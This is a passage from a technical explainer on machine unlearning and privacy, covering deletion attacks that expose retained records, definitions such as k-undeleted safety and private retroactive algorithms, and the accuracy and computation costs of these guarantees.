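Even when requests are fixed in advance, deletions can expose people who stay in the data. The exact median is one example, and the counting task of Cohen and colleagues is another.

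In the simplest version, each record is a number from 1 to n. The developer publishes how many of these numbers occur a number of times that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Adding or removing one record changes this count by at most 1, so a little noise protects everyone in a single release. Half of the numbers, chosen at random, each belong to one real person. The attacker controls another 3n copies of every number and proceeds as follows:

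1. Choose a group of numbers and delete two copies of each. The attacker's remaining copies of those numbers leave a remainder of 1.
2. If a real person holds one of those numbers, the remainder becomes 2. The published count therefore shows roughly how many people hold a number in the group.
3. Delete one more copy of each number in the group, which resets the remainders, and choose another group.

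About n such answers are enough to reconstruct almost the entire set of real people, unless the published counts have errors on the order of √n. Cohen and colleagues then build the questions into the task itself, which greatly reduces the number of records the attacker must control.

Self-referential guarantees do not prevent this attack either. In the full version of their paper, Cohen and colleagues list the definition of Sekhari and colleagues among those the attack affects.

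Experiments with trained classifiers suggest the same. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* tested five unlearning algorithms on six datasets and found that unlearning can make retained records easier to identify as training data. In *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025), the attackers are users who request deletion and then compare the models from before and after the deletion.

Cohen and colleagues propose a definition to protect people whose records are not deleted. An algorithm is k-undeleted-safe if there is a simulator that, for every dataset and every sequence of up to k deletions, can reproduce the distribution of all the published outputs from only the first output and the values of the deleted records, without access to the retained data. A free reference, by contrast, is given the retained data but not the deleted data. The paper also includes versions for attackers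 who choose their deletions as they go.

An exact sum meets this definition, because anyone who knows the first sum and the deleted values can compute every later sum. An exact median fails the definition if the developer recomputes it after each deletion, but meets it if the developer publishes the median once and then ignores every request, as Cohen and colleagues point out. The definition limits what deletions reveal about other people and does not require the developer to delete anything, so it can only supplement an unlearning guarantee.

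Adaptive requests can also make the model worse for the people who remain. Cianfarani and Cohen trained image classifiers on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images, deleted 9,000 and retrained exactly. Accuracy was 83.2% after random deletions but 62.7% when an adversary who knew the whole training set repeatedly chose the images that contributed most to accuracy, re-ranking them after each round. Simulated users who reacted to the model's confidence on their own images, or to a membership inference attack, did about as much damage whether or not they adapted.

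### What the stronger guarantees cost

The main drawback of protecting against adaptive requests is lower accuracy before anyone asks for deletion. The developer largely has to give up the noise-free original model that the empty-request form allows, because people base their requests on that model. Cohen and colleagues object that Chourasia and Shah's definition therefore excludes simple services such as exact sums and public bulletin boards.

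The extra computation can be modest. Chourasia and Shah train with noisy gradient descent and answer each request with a few more noisy steps on the updated data, so the noise that protects the remaining records also erases the deleted ones. Their theorem gives the number of steps for convex losses. For example, with 100,000 records, 100 parameters, q = 10, a privacy budget of 1, a deletion budget of 0.1, and a regularised loss whose greatest curvature is at most ten times its least, training takes about 590 passes through the data. Replacing up to 79 records takes about 157 passes. The deletion guarantee alone requires 93 of these, and the rest restore accuracy.

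The amount of noise needed depends on whom the guarantee protects. Suppose a developer publishes a differentially private sum and answers each deletion request by subtracting the deleted value from the published sum. Cohen and colleagues show that this protects the remaining people with a single draw of noise, however many deletions follow. Each later output also has the same distribution as a fresh noisy sum of the retained data. However, anyone who compares two consecutive outputs learns the deleted value exactly. Protecting the deleted people against this comparison as well requires error that grows at least logarithmically with the number of deletions.

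Kaplan, Kohen and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms*, ask for protection of both groups over the whole sequence. Their definition has two parts:

- Retroactivity compares the algorithm with itself. If two histories leave the same data from some point onwards, all the later answers must have the same joint distribution, which excludes leaks through stored state.
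- Differential privacy covers the complete sequence of answers, so adding or removing any one update may barely change its distribution. One person's arrival and deletion are two updates, so group privacy has to cover the pair.

Retroactivity alone would not prevent the leak in the sum example, because recomputing the sum after each request satisfies retroactivity. The privacy condition does prevent it. The main definition fixes the updates in advance, and an appendix extends the privacy condition to adaptive updates.

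For counts, sums and some clustering methods, Kaplan and colleagues find that adding retroactivity to privacy causes essentially no further loss of accuracy. But keeping a long sequence of releases private already takes a lot of noise. Their version of the standard method reuses noise across overlapping time intervals. With it, a count published 1,024 times at ε = 1 can need noise with a standard deviation of nearly 100, compared with 1.4 for a single release.

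For some tasks, requiring an algorithm to be both private and retroactive leads to larger errors than requiring privacy alone. When the developer publishes the number of distinct values in the data, a private algorithm can be much more accurate on easy sequences, such as those with no deletions, than in the worst case. Kaplan and colleagues prove that a private and retroactive algorithm must have the large worst-case error even if nobody ever deletes a record.
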